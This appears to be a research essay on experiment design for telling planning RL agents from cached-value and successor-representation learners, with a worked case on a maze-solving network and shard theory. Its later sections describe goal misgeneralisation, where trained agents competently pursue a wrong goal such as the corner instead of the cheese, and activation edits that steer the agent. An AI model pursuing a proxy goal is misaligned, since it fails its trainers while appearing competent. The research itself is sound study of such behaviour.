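Each branch is four moves long. Entering L4 gives a reward of 4, and entering R4 gives a reward of 2. Entering either one ends the run, and no other move gives a reward. L4 is red and R4 is blue, so the agent can tell them apart. With a discount rate of 0.9, a reward on the fourth move is multiplied by 0.9³ = 0.729. Going left is therefore worth 4 × 0.729 = 2.916, and going right is worth 2 × 0.729 = 1.458.

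Some training runs should start inside the right branch. Otherwise an agent that settles on the left branch early may never learn that R4 gives a reward of 2, and then it has no reason to switch when the left branch gets worse. Once the agent reliably goes left from J, the experimenter saves a copy and starts every test from that copy, so what the agent learns in one test can't affect the next.

The branches are one-way so that the agent can't return to the junction after finding a changed reward. Suppose the experimenter lowers the left reward and puts a Q-learning agent at L3. If the agent could walk back to J and turn left again, ordinary learning would gradually lower its stored value for turning left, and it would eventually switch to the right branch without planning. The branches should be one-way from the start of training, because blocking the way back later would itself be a change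 of route.

### Cutting the reward on the left

In the first revaluation test, the experimenter cuts the reward at L4 from 4 to 1 and repeatedly starts the agent at L3 until it has learned the new reward. The experimenter then switches learning off, puts the agent at J and records its first move. If learning stayed on, an agent with stored values could go left, get 1 instead of 4 and start correcting those values.

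An agent that plans to the end of the branch now values left at 1 × 0.729 = 0.729 and right at 1.458, so it goes right. A Q-learning agent has corrected only its entry for L3, and its entry for turning left at J is still 2.916, so it goes left.

Starting the local runs at L3 determines how far ahead the agent has to look. An agent that simulates two moves and then reads a stored value gets the old value of L2, which is 3.6, discounts it to 2.916 and goes left. An agent that simulates three moves gets the new value of L3, which is 1, and goes right. If the local runs had started at L1, one simulated move would have been enough, because the agent would have corrected the values of all three cells. With longer branches, the same test can measure how many moves ahead an agent plans.

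Two controls check whether the agent switches for reasons other than planning. In the first, a copy of the agent gets the same runs from L3 with the reward still at 4, and should keep going left. In the second, the reward for another copy falls only to 3. Left is then worth 2.187, still more than right, so a planner would keep going left. An agent that avoids any place where it got less than it expected would switch whether the reward fell to 3 or to 1.

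If Turner is right that agents come to value the things that went with reward, an agent might go left because it values the red cell itself. Cutting the reward leaves the red cell in place, so this agent would keep going left even if it planned perfectly. The experimenter can avoid this problem by putting four pieces of food at L4 and later removing three, or by changing the route and keeping the endpoints the same.

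### Swapping the ends of the branches

In the second revaluation test, the rewards go back to 4 and 2, but the last move from L3 now leads to the blue cell, which gives a reward of 2, and the last move from R3 leads to the red cell, which gives 4. The agent learns this only from runs that start at L3 and R3. A planner works out that left is now worth 1.458 and right 2.916, so it goes right. A Q-learning agent again goes left.

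This test is needed because an agent with a successor representation, which stores how much it can expect to visit each state, can pass the first one without planning. Carvalho and colleagues define the stored figures as

$$M(s,\tilde{s})=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbb{1}[s_{t+1}=\tilde{s}]\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big]$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the agent enters state *s̃* at that step and 0 if it doesn't. To choose at a junction, the agent needs one such figure for each first move. For going left from J, the figure for the red cell is 0.729. When the red cell's reward falls to 1, the agent multiplies 0.729 by 1, gets the right answer and switches. When the ends trade places, the figure for the red cell is out of date, but the agent still multiplies it by 4, gets 2.916 and goes left.

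The colours matter because an agent that recognised the end cells only by their position would experience the swap as two changed rewards, and a successor-representation learner would pass. The branches have no forks because the stored expectations depend on the policy the agent followed while learning them. If the left branch forked and the agent always took the same turn, it would have stored almost no expected visits to the other side. A large new reward there would not affect its choice at J, even though only a reward had changed.

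Momennejad and colleagues ran a similar pair of tests on people in 2017, in an experiment that Carvalho and colleagues review. Participants learned two sequences of images, one ending in $10 and the other in $1. They then saw only the second half of each sequence. For some, the payments had swapped, and for others the sequences now led to each other's endings. When participants then chose a starting image, they adjusted to both changes but did significantly better when the payments had swapped. In another version, people made choices along the way, and a state they had learned to skip became valuable. They found this about as hard as the changed sequences. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine planning with a successor representation.

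The same review describes a model by Geerts and colleagues that explains the partial success without planning. Its learner tracks which of its predictions tend to rise and fall together. When a prediction near the end of a sequence changes, the learner also adjusts the related prediction at the start, without revisiting it. An artificial agent could pass the swap test in the same way. But its adjustments would depend on correlations from training, so they should fail in a new grid built from familiar corridors, where a planner with a good world model would still succeed.

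### Changing a cue that affects no outcome

For the context test, the experimenter trains a new agent in the same grid, with cheese at the left end and a marked corner at the right end. Research on a trained maze network also features this pairing. Both are four moves from the junction, J, and give the same reward. A lamp at J is sometimes lit and sometimes dark, but it doesn't affect where moves lead or what reward they earn.

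Agents often choose with some randomness, so the models need to predict probabilities. A common rule is

$$P(\text{cheese})=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left[-\beta\cdot 0.729\,(w_{\text{cheese}}-w_{\text{corner}})\right]}$$

where *w* is the weight the agent puts on each end and β is its choice sensitivity. The higher β is, the more reliably the agent picks the option with the higher score. Let β be 4 and the weight on the corner 1.5. A model B agent has a cheese shard with a weight of 2 when the lamp is lit and 1 when it is dark, so it picks the cheese 81 percent of the time in the light and 19 percent in the dark. A model C agent with equal weights picks the cheese 50 percent of the time in both. If its fixed weights were 2 and 1.5, it would pick the cheese 81 percent of the time in both. A preference for cheese is therefore compatible with a fixed objective, and only the difference between lit and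 dark counts against one.

Shards depend on the history of reward, so the lamp needs to be linked to it. One way is to train the agent with a visible gate that blocks the corner branch whenever the lamp is lit and the cheese branch whenever it is dark. The agent is then rewarded for different actions depending on the lamp, but the lamp carries no information about the reward at either end. The agent also needs a few runs that start inside each branch under the unfamiliar lighting, so it can learn that the reward there is the same. Too many of these runs would reinforce both shards in both contexts and weaken the effect the test is meant to detect. During the test, both gates are open.

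A model A agent could produce the same 81 and 19 percent without planning, using one heuristic that turns it left in the light and another that turns it right in the dark. To tell it from a model B agent, the experimenter can lengthen the cheese branch to eight moves, in view of the agent. The cheese then counts for 0.9⁷, or 0.478, of its weight. Under model B, the agent should now pick the cheese 37 percent of the time in the light and 8 percent in the dark. If the agent's heuristics respond only to the lamp, the figures should stay at 81 and 19 percent.

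The table gives each agent's first move from J in the two revaluation tests, and its response to the lamp.

| Agent | Left reward cut to 1 | Ends swapped | Lamp changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, cached heuristics | left | left | may shift, if training linked the lamp to a move |
| Successor-representation learner | right | left | no shift if it values each end the same way in both contexts |
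| Planner that simulates two moves, then reads stored values | left | left | depends on its values |
| Model B, planning to the end | right | right | 81% cheese when lit, 19% when dark |
| Model C, planning to the end | right | right | same percentage when lit and dark |

### Which methods have passed the LoCA test

The rewards of 4, 2 and 1 come from the Local Change Adaptation test, or LoCA, which van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues introduced in *The LoCA Regret* (2020). They based it on neuroscientists' tests of animals and people. In their gridworld of 25 by 4 cells, one end pays 4 and the other pays 2. After an agent has learned this, the better end's reward drops to 1, and the agent trains only in a small zone around that end, behind a one-way passage. It then trains in the whole grid again, with regular tests from the middle. The score is

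$$\text{regret}=\sum_i (1-f_i)\,\Delta$$

where *fᵢ* is the share of runs in test *i* that reach the end now paying more, and Δ is the number of training steps between tests. An agent that switches at once scores zero.

| Method | Thousands of steps lost when learning the new task from scratch | Thousands lost after the local change |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 68.3 | 39.5 |
| Sarsa, another model-free method | 30.1 | 14.9 |
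| World model with full planning | 7.3 | 0.0 |
| One-step world model with limited planning | 43.0 | 1.7 |
| Two-step world model with limited planning | 40.3 | 24.9 |
| Five-step world model with limited planning | 34.5 | 34.8 |

Full planning still scored zero when van Seijen and colleagues slowed its learning tenfold or made its state space five times larger by adding an irrelevant variable. The five-step model learned a new task faster than the one-step model but did about 20 times worse after the local change. Where the agent will be in five steps depends on how it acts in between, so the five-step model's predictions were out of date once the best policy changed.

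Van Seijen and colleagues also tested MuZero, a DeepMind program that searches with a learned world model and had set records on Atari video games. In a task where a weak car has to rock its way up a hill, MuZero lost at least 2,240 steps, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa, a model-free method. MuZero still fell short of ideal planning.

In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) replaced the score with a pass-or-fail result. They argued that almost any learning method recovers once it can explore the whole grid again, so the speed of recovery is weak evidence about whether an agent plans. An agent passes if its average return is close to the best possible both before the change and after training in the small zone. An agent that never masters the original task gets neither result.

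They first compared three simple planners in the gridworld, with a quarter of all moves going in a random direction. All three learned the original task about equally fast, but only the first passed the test. It used a one-step world model to update the values of cells chosen at random from the whole grid. The second updated only the value of the cell it was in, so what it learned in the small zone never spread to the rest of the grid. The third used a two-step model and had the same problem with outdated behaviour as in 2020. After the change, the two planners that failed mostly moved back and forth and earned less than model-free Sarsa, which kept walking to the old end and collecting 1, so average return is a poor way to rank agents that have failed.

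Wan and colleagues then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn world models from images, on a simulated two-jointed arm, and both failed. These agents train their world models on a replay buffer, a store of past experience. With a large buffer, old records of the reward of 4 kept DreamerV2's prediction too high. When the experimenters emptied the buffer at the change and refilled it from the small zone, DreamerV2 predicted the new reward correctly but forgot the rewards everywhere else. A modified Dyna with a linear world model passed the test on the car task, but a version with neural networks did not.

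Selective forgetting solved this problem in small tasks. In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) deleted the oldest records only from the neighbourhood of each new one. PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a neural-network version of Dyna all then passed. In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) got the same kinds of agent to pass sooner by modelling different regions separately. Their agents also coped with noisy rewards and with a small zone that became slippery after the change. Splitting a world model by region divides the agent's predictions, not its values, so it doesn't make the agent fit model B.

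A successor representation is enough to pass the reward test in the junction grid, so Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues go too far when they describe this kind of adaptation as impossible without an internal world model. The successor representation would do worse in LoCA's open grid, because its stored expectations would assume that the agent heads for the old end. LoCA also can't show that an agent plans when it chooses. Dyna and Dreamer passed, but they use their world models in the background to improve stored values or a policy. A pass is therefore evidence that an agent can use a world model, or something close to one, to work out how a local change affects other states. PlaNet does plan at decision time, and the original version failed because its world model was wrong, so a failure may mean only that the world model is out of date.

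If an agent fails, it helps to compare its predicted rewards with the true ones, as both groups did. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) similarly recommends testing whether, after a local change, the agent revises what changed and retains what didn't. An agent that goes left at J because it has forgotten R4's reward has failed differently from one that never uses its world model.

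### Replay between the change and the choice

An agent with stored values can pass both revaluation tests if it has time to replay old experience. Suppose the left reward falls to 1, and a Q-learning agent then replays its moves from L2 to L3, L1 to L2, and J to L1, in that order. If each replay fully updates the stored value, the values become 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, and the agent now prefers to go right. The grid has eight different moves. If the agent keeps one up-to-date record of each and replays them at random, it needs 24 replayed moves on average before its stored value for going left from J reflects the new reward.

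Animals may do something similar. While rats rest or sleep, hippocampal cells that respond to particular places fire in rapid sequences that retrace earlier routes. Carvalho and colleagues describe a model by Mattar and Daw in which, after an unexpected reward, it is most useful to replay the last move first, then the one before it, and so on back along the route. A rat that rests between a revaluation and a test could therefore start the test with stored values that are already correct.

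In an artificial agent, the experimenter can turn off replay and background planning after the last local run. If the agent then stops switching at J, it had been relying on updates made before the choice. This result would show only that the agent doesn't need to search when it chooses, not that it lacks a world model, because those earlier updates can still use one.

### Frozen networks and broad training

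Most networks that researchers examine no longer learn. Without memory, such a network can't learn from runs at L3 that a reward has changed, so the change has to be visible from J, for example on a map of the red and blue cells. But then the test no longer depends on information spreading from one place to another, because the network receives a new picture and may have learned which move goes with such pictures. The best remedy is to change something that stayed constant throughout training. If the cheese moved from run to run but the walls never did, the experimenter should move the walls.

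A network with memory can adapt while its weights stay frozen, but that doesn't show that it plans either. In *From Memories to Maps* (2025), Fang and Rajan trained a small transformer on many 5-by-5 gridworlds. The network received a record of another agent's exploration of each grid and had to choose good moves from a given cell. The cells' appearance and the reward's location varied between grids, but the connections between cells stayed the same. In new grids, the network chose nearly optimal moves after a single encounter with the reward in the record. In over 60 percent of tests, it also took shortcuts through cells missing from the record, compared with 2 percent for chance.

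This looks like planning with a map, and earlier researchers had inferred planning from the behaviour of similar agents. Fang and Rajan examined the network's internal computations and found no sign that it traced a path from its position to the goal or relied on learned values. It seemed to place the cells on a plane, work out the direction of the goal and move that way, which always works in an open grid. No training grid had a wall across the direct line, so adding one would be a good test of whether the network can find a route around it.

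The network used a different method when Fang and Rajan trained it on mazes that branch like a tree. While reading the record, it marked the moves on the path between the entrance and the reward. When choosing a move, it only had to check whether it was on that path, and if not, it headed back toward the entrance. A network can therefore do much of its route-finding before it has to choose a move. Training on many revaluation problems could produce a network that solves new ones this way, so the experimenter should hold back whole kinds of change from training, such as every swap of routes, and not only particular layouts.

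Language-model agents usually get news of a change as text. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* notes that their performance can depend strongly on where in a long input the relevant information appears. An agent that goes left after being told that L4 now gives a reward of 1 may just have overlooked the sentence. Moving the sentence around, and separately asking the agent what reward L4 gives, would help rule this out.

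### False context effects

A planner with a fixed objective can also respond to the lamp if the light makes its choices noisier. Suppose its weights are always 2 for cheese and 1.5 for the corner, but its choice sensitivity is 4 in the dark and 1 in the light. It picks the cheese 81 percent of the time in the dark and 59 percent in the light. Extra noise moves choices toward 50 percent but never past it, so a reversal from 81 to 19 percent is much better evidence for model B than a drop from 81 to 59.

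The lamp could also activate a habit of turning left, just as new wallpaper might shift control from habit to planning. The experimenter can check for a left-turning habit by running the test in a mirror image of the grid, with the cheese on the right. An agent with a context-dependent cheese shard will turn right toward the cheese, while an agent with a habit will still turn left. The agent must have seen the mirrored grid in training, or its novelty becomes another difference between the conditions.

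A third possibility is that the lamp changes what the agent predicts. Animals often learn separate expectations for separate contexts. For example, an association that has faded in one place can return when the animal goes back to where it learned the association. Carvalho and colleagues explain this by supposing that animals infer their current context and use the predictions for that context. An agent that wrongly expects less reward from the corner in the light would choose the cheese more often there, even with a fixed objective. The runs inside each branch under both kinds of lighting are meant to prevent this error, but the experimenter should also check the agent's predictions wherever they are accessible.

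### Objectives that fit any result

Model C could fit the 81 and 19 percent if its objective counted cheese in the light and cheese in the dark as different outcomes. In fact, any policy maximises a utility function that gives 1 point for each action the policy recommends and 0 for every other action. Before the test, the experimenter therefore has to list what counts as part of an outcome. In the junction grid, that could be the end cell, its payment and the number of moves, but not the lamp.

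A list like this also has to include everything the agent might care about. If the lamp heated the cheese and the list left that out, a preference for warm food would be mistaken for a context effect. The experimenter controls the grid and can make sure that the lamp has no effects. Outside a gridworld, it is much harder to show that a feature of the context is irrelevant to everything an agent might care about.

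Model B has the same weakness if its weights can take any value in each context. With one adjustable weight for lit and another for dark, it could match any pair of percentages. Its predictions can fail only if the experimenter fits the weights to one set of choices and uses them to predict another, as with the 37 and 8 percent for the longer cheese branch.

*The detour problem in a stochastic environment* (Fakhari, Khodadadi and Busemeyer, 2017) reports a test of this kind with people. Participants learned to cross a grid of 4 by 7 cells with invisible obstacles and penalties, some of them random. The researchers later blocked the best route on about a third of the test trials. They fitted 12 models of learning and planning to choices made before any blockage, then used the same parameters to predict the detours. Models of planning with a learned world model predicted the detours better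 than simple heuristics did. In the first experiment, the shortest route also had the worst expected value, so the researchers could tell from a participant's route whether they were simply heading for the goal.

This was a weaker test of planning than the junction grid in one respect, because participants met the blockage only one cell away from where they chose a detour. Information about the blockage therefore didn't have to propagate far to affect that choice. The study's method of separating fitting from prediction would work for any agent.

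### What to fix in advance

The experimenter should write down several decisions before the first test, because each of them could otherwise be adjusted to rescue a favoured model:

- What counts as an outcome, and which features count only as context.
- How well an agent must do before the change to qualify. Fakhari and colleagues excluded one of their first 20 participants for not having learned the best route.
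- Where the local runs start, how many there are, and how much replay or background planning the agent gets before it has to choose.
- When to measure. In an 8 by 8 gridworld, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues found that agents with very large ordinary replay buffers came close to the best possible return after the change, then got worse as old records from the rest of the grid dropped out. The verdict on those agents depends on the date of the test.
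- Which choices set the weights and the sensitivity, and which ones the models must then predict.
- How large a difference between contexts counts as a shift.

The last decision determines how many runs the experiment needs. Twenty runs per context are plenty to detect a change from 81 to 19 percent. If the cheese weight moved only between 1.6 and 1.4, model B would predict 57 and 43 percent. An 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the 5 percent significance level would require about 180 runs per context.

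You can often read the probability of each move directly from a neural network's output, in which case repeated runs in the same grid add nothing. Variation between layouts and between training runs matters more. A hundred choices by one network are evidence about that network, but another trained on the same rewards from a different random start might respond to the lamp differently. Shard theory holds that an agent's values depend heavily on the path its training takes, so its defenders in particular have reason to train many agents and report how much the agents differ.

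## A worked case: the maze network that goes to the cheese or to the corner

The choice between cheese and a corner in the context test comes from a real network. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese, which they kept in or near the top-right corner. When they moved the cheese elsewhere, the mouse often ran to the corner instead. Turner and collaborators later examined one of these networks to see whether shard theory described it.

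### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. In the platform game CoinRun, they put the coin at the right-hand end of every training level. When they placed it at random, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In their main maze experiment, the cheese was exactly in the corner throughout training. In new mazes with the cheese somewhere else, the mouse navigated to the corner and ignored the cheese. Goals can also misgeneralise over visual features. An agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line.

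Their formal definition compares two explanations of a path τ through the environment:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

The first sum is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some reward function *R*. The second is its probability if the agent is following some policy *d* that need not pursue anything. Each η gives the prior plausibility of the candidates. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new environment and the first probability is on average higher than the second. The definition concerns only behaviour, so a mouse with only cached heuristics (model A) could meet it as easily as a planner.

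More varied training helps. When 2 percent of CoinRun's training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the coin far more often. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved why such levels matter. Suppose the best possible return is 1 and running to the corner costs the mouse reward in only one training maze out of a thousand. A mouse that always runs to the corner then falls at most 0.001 short of the best average return, so training that stops within 0.001 of the best may produce that mouse. They also proved that the problem disappears if an adversary chooses the training mazes to maximise the mouse's regret, because it would keep choosing mazes with the cheese far from the corner. Such mazes must be available in training, and the reward in them must be correct.

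### The network with cheese in a 5 by 5 region

Langosco and colleagues also varied the size of the region where the cheese could appear. To their surprise, the mouse still relied on location until the region was quite large. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) mainly studied the network trained with the cheese always in the top-right 5 by 5 squares. Turner supervised the project.

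This network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across an image. It has no memory, and at each step it receives a 64-by-64-pixel image of the whole maze and outputs probabilities for moving in each direction or staying put. The mouse always starts at the bottom left of a maze of up to 25 by 25 squares. Training covered 100,000 mazes and 200 million steps. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the run. By the end of training, the mouse reached the cheese in nearly every run.

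A mouse that simply ran to the corner would often have missed cheese elsewhere in the region, so "go to the corner" did not maximise training reward. A defender of the work used this point to argue against the idea that training selects goals mainly for how much reward they bring, in the discussion of Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues' *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), an earlier forum post about the same project. In the defender's view, the network learned several goals that are active in different situations.

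But the goals could maximise reward together. A mouse that heads for the top-right region and then goes to any cheese nearby would find the cheese in every training maze. Training never rewarded it for noticing cheese at the other end of the maze.

### Predicting the choice at a fork

The mazes have no loops, so there is only one shortest path between any two squares. In many mazes, the paths to the cheese and to the corner start together and separate at what Mini and colleagues call the *decision square*. If the cheese is on the way to the corner, there is no such square, and we can't tell from the mouse's route which of the two it prefers.

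Mini and colleagues ran the mouse in 10,000 random mazes. They dropped the mazes without a decision square and those with cheese in the training region, which left 5,239 runs. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of these, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. They used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, to predict the outcome, and tested the predictions on mazes they had held back.

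The team began with 11 features of the maze, six of which beat the 71.4 percent baseline when used alone. Only three of these kept the same sign when the team put all six into a regression and repeated it on 2,000 random splits of the data: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and both the walking and straight-line distances from the decision square to the cheese. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese as each distance increased. In the forum discussion, the team reported that the distance from the cheese to the corner did change sign a few times when they used random subsets of the features, though the discarded features did so more often.

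| Features used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None, always predicting "cheese" | 71.4% |
| Cheese to corner, straight line | 77.3% |
| Decision square to cheese, walking and straight line | 75.9% |
| Cheese to corner, plus walking distance to cheese | 81.7% |
| Cheese to corner, plus straight-line distance to cheese | 81.9% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| All six that beat the baseline alone | 84.1% |

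The three features remove more than a third of the baseline's errors. The mouse picks its moves partly at random, so even a correct account of the network would leave some errors.

Mini and colleagues concluded that the mouse pursues different goals depending on the maze. Being able to predict where the mouse goes isn't enough to establish this, because a planner with a fixed objective would also go to the cheese more often when it was close. The conclusion depends on which distances predict the mouse's choice.

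### Straight lines and walking distances

Suppose the mouse has fixed values *c* for the cheese and *k* for the corner, which are *m* and *n* steps from the decision square. A planner with discount rate γ would compare

$$c\,\gamma^{\,m-1} \quad\text{with}\quad k\,\gamma^{\,n-1}$$

This objective depends only on the numbers of steps. Suppose two mazes have the same number of steps to the corner, and the cheese is six steps away in both. In the first, the corridor to the cheese is straight, so the cheese is six squares away in a straight line. In the second, the corridor goes two squares up, two across and two down, so the cheese is only two squares away, behind a wall. A planner with this objective would make the same choice in both mazes, but Mini and colleagues' regression predicts that the mouse goes for the cheese more often in the second.

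Straight-line distance is therefore like the lamp in the context test, because it doesn't affect how soon the mouse arrives or what it gets. Turner proposed looking for this effect before the project began. In training, the mouse made its rewarded moves toward cheese when the cheese was nearby, and shard theory predicts that a cheese shard will be most active in situations that look similar.

The effect of the distance from cheese to corner, the strongest of the three features, is also hard to reconcile with the simple planner. The forum post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* describes a mouse that takes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner but refuses a two-square detour in another maze, where the cheese is further from the corner. A fixed value for cheese can't easily explain why it refuses the shorter detour. However, the cheese's location is part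 of the outcome, and a mouse could have a fixed preference for ending up near the corner.

### How much the regression can bear

Turner and Grietzer wrote down a fixed objective of this kind. Their imagined mouse gets some value on every turn, and gets more the closer it is to the corner. It also gets a constant bonus for reaching the cheese. It discounts the future and doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the run. Going to distant cheese then means spending many turns far from the corner, so the mouse gives up a lot of value, while it gives up little by going to cheese near the corner. This could explain the effects of walking distance and of the distance from cheese to corner. Turner and Grietzer doubted that this objective would predict the mouse's choices well. They said it deserved a fair test, but they did not run one.

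The case against a fixed objective therefore rests largely on the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, which has the weakest evidence of the three. Its correlation with walking distance is 0.886, so a regression can use either in place of the other. Removing either one lowers accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points, or about seven mazes in a validation set of about 1,050, while removing both lowers it by 5.1 points.

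The researchers also tested the effect of walking distance by editing mazes by hand. When they lengthened the path to the cheese without changing any straight-line distance, the mouse became less likely to turn toward the cheese. They had mixed results when they tried to change only the straight-line distance.

They also ran the mouse in a second batch of 10,000 mazes. In that batch, dropping the straight-line distance to the cheese from the three-feature regression did not reduce its accuracy. Mini and colleagues state in their paper that their conclusions held on a second dataset and don't mention this exception, though the team had disclosed it in the forum discussion. The paper does report smaller regressions for 13 networks with training regions from 3 by 3 to 15 by 15. Walking distance and the distance from cheese to corner had negative coefficients in all 13. The coefficient for straight-line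 distance to the cheese was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one.

The regression also leaves out the length of the walk to the corner, which should matter to a discounting mouse as much as the length of the walk to the cheese. An earlier version of the analysis included the straight-line distance from the decision square to the corner. The mouse was more likely to choose the cheese when the corner was further away. The researchers had expected the opposite and suspected a statistical artefact. A commenter pointed out that a mouse that avoids long walks would behave this way. That seems right, so the researchers set aside a result that a discounted objective predicts.

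Even a robust straight-line effect would have another possible explanation. Cheese that is close in a straight line is usually also close by path, so the network might use straight-line distance to estimate path length. A mouse that valued cheese and corner the same way everywhere, but misjudged the length of winding paths, would favour nearby cheese behind a wall. Ruling this out would require measuring how accurately the network represents path length, or fitting a model of such a mouse and a shard-based model to the same runs and comparing their predictions in new mazes.

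### Moving the cheese inside the network

Mini and colleagues also looked inside the network. About halfway through, it has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers, called activations, that roughly corresponds to the maze. By inspecting the channels visually, they found 11 whose positive activations followed the cheese when they moved it.

To check whether the 11 channels carry the cheese's location, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with activations from other mazes. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the decision square in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's location but seem to carry a little other information.

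Next, they set a single activation in channel 55 to 5.5, out of 32,768 activations in that layer, and left the rest of the network alone. The mouse often went to the part of the maze that corresponded to the edited activation, ignoring the real cheese. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better. To score an edit, they took the probability of each correct move along the shortest path to the target and computed the geometric mean:

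$$P_{\text{path}}=\Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}$$

Averaged over every target square in 13-by-13 mazes, this was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11. A mouse that made each correct move with probability 0.647 would have only about a 1.3 percent chance of completing a ten-step path without deviating, but it could still arrive after a detour, so these figures are not success rates.

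Turner roughly estimated, without computing success rates, that editing about 11 activations would get the mouse to the top left about half the time and to the bottom right about 14 percent of the time. The measurements showed a similar pattern, with targets becoming harder to reach the further they were from the path to the top-right corner. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, which suggests the network has other ways of tracking cheese.

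The researchers also computed a *cheese vector* for each maze by subtracting the layer's activations without cheese from its activations with cheese:

$$V_{\text{cheese}}=A(\text{maze with cheese})-A(\text{same maze without cheese})$$

They computed the cheese vector with the mouse at its starting square, then subtracted it wherever the mouse went. In 100 mazes, this greatly reduced the probability that the mouse would turn toward the cheese at the decision square. Using random numbers of similar size instead made the mouse's behaviour incoherent, so the cheese vector's effect didn't come only from damaging the network. Adding the cheese vector instead of subtracting it had no effect.

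The researchers made a similar vector for the corner by comparing each maze with a version whose open path reached further up. Adding it made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the mouse less likely to do so. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

### A motive or a belief about where the cheese is

*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* called these channels part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese. A commenter asked why the channels weren't simply the mouse's belief about where the cheese was. If someone moves the cheese, the part of an agent that ought to change is its model of the world.

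Turner answered that "cheese-seeking motivation" was shorthand for the part of the computation that attracts the mouse to a target, which is the cheese if there is any. The channels belong to that computation, so editing them changes the motivation in his sense. He added that any motive must eventually break down into steps that don't look like motives. Another reply on the team's behalf gave the more specific reason that channels such as 42 and 88 track the cheese but seem to make the mouse more likely to pursue it under slightly different conditions. Editing channel 42 affected a smaller part of the maze than editing channel 55 or 88.

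Turner's answer is reasonable if "motive" covers the whole route from seeing cheese to moving toward it, but it removes model B's distinction between what an agent predicts and the values and weights of its shards. To show that an edit changed a value or a weight, a researcher would have to make the mouse care more or less about cheese without changing its information about where the cheese is.

The interventions look more like changes to that information. Subtracting the cheese vector often makes the mouse behave exactly as it does when the cheese is missing from the image. A cheese vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position, whereas turning down a desire for cheese should work wherever the cheese is. The failure of the added vector also fits, because the mouse already registers the cheese and a stronger signal adds no new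 information. The difference between channels 42 and 55 is the best evidence for something closer to a shard, but the team described it from examples and didn't measure it across mazes.

The commenter also doubted that editing beliefs would reliably control a more capable agent, because it would be hard to know which plan a given false belief would produce. Turner agreed and said he was more interested in learning how training forms motives.

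### Where the wrong turn comes from

A later analysis of the same network found channels near its output that favoured particular directions. When the channel for "right" had a strong signal, the mouse went right 98 percent of the time, whether the cheese was in the training region or elsewhere. With cheese in the training region, the path to the cheese also went right in 98 percent of these cases. With cheese elsewhere, it did so in only 33 percent, and in the other 67 percent the path to the corner went right.

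The last layers therefore respond to the signal in the same way in familiar and unfamiliar mazes. The error arises earlier, where the network computes a direction that leads to the cheese in training but often to the corner in unfamiliar mazes. The researcher then put cheese in the bottom-right corner of 1,000 mazes and switched off the corresponding channel for "up". The mouse found the cheese in 52 percent of the mazes, compared with 40 percent before, so the channel affects the mouse's moves and isn't merely correlated with them. The researcher didn't establish why the signal points to the corner, but guessed that the network learned early in training to go there and later only partly unlearned it.

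Another researcher measured from how far away the cheese attracted the mouse in 15-by-15 mazes with no walls. Without cheese, the mouse tended toward the top right when it was near an edge or corner, but showed no clear preference in the middle. Adding cheese changed the mouse's moves near the cheese but hardly affected them far away. The cheese's effect on the network's activations also faded sharply once the mouse was about four diagonal squares away.

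A simple classifier reading the network's activations could still detect almost perfectly, at nearly every layer, whether the maze contained cheese. So the mouse's indifference to distant cheese doesn't come from a failure to detect it. This fits a cheese shard that activates at close range, but it also fits discounting combined with random choice, because a heavily discounted reward barely changes the move probabilities. Removing the walls also makes straight-line and walking distance nearly the same, so this experiment can't separate the two explanations. The network was also never trained on mazes without walls.

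### Which model fits the mouse

The results support shard theory's account of early learning better than its account of mature agents. The mouse has at least two learned tendencies, and cheese has more influence in situations that resemble training. These findings are enough to reject a planner that discounts accurately and assigns one fixed value to cheese and another to the corner. But Model C allows more complicated objectives, and Turner and Grietzer's own example remains untested.

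Model B has no clear advantage over model A here, because none of these experiments shows that the mouse predicts the outcomes of its options. It could be using two cached heuristics with different triggers, heading for the top right by habit and turning toward cheese when cheese is close. The direction channels near the output don't rule out planning, since a planner also has to turn its decision into a move. But model A explains the behaviour with a simpler mechanism, and Turner thought search would be awkward for a convolutional network.

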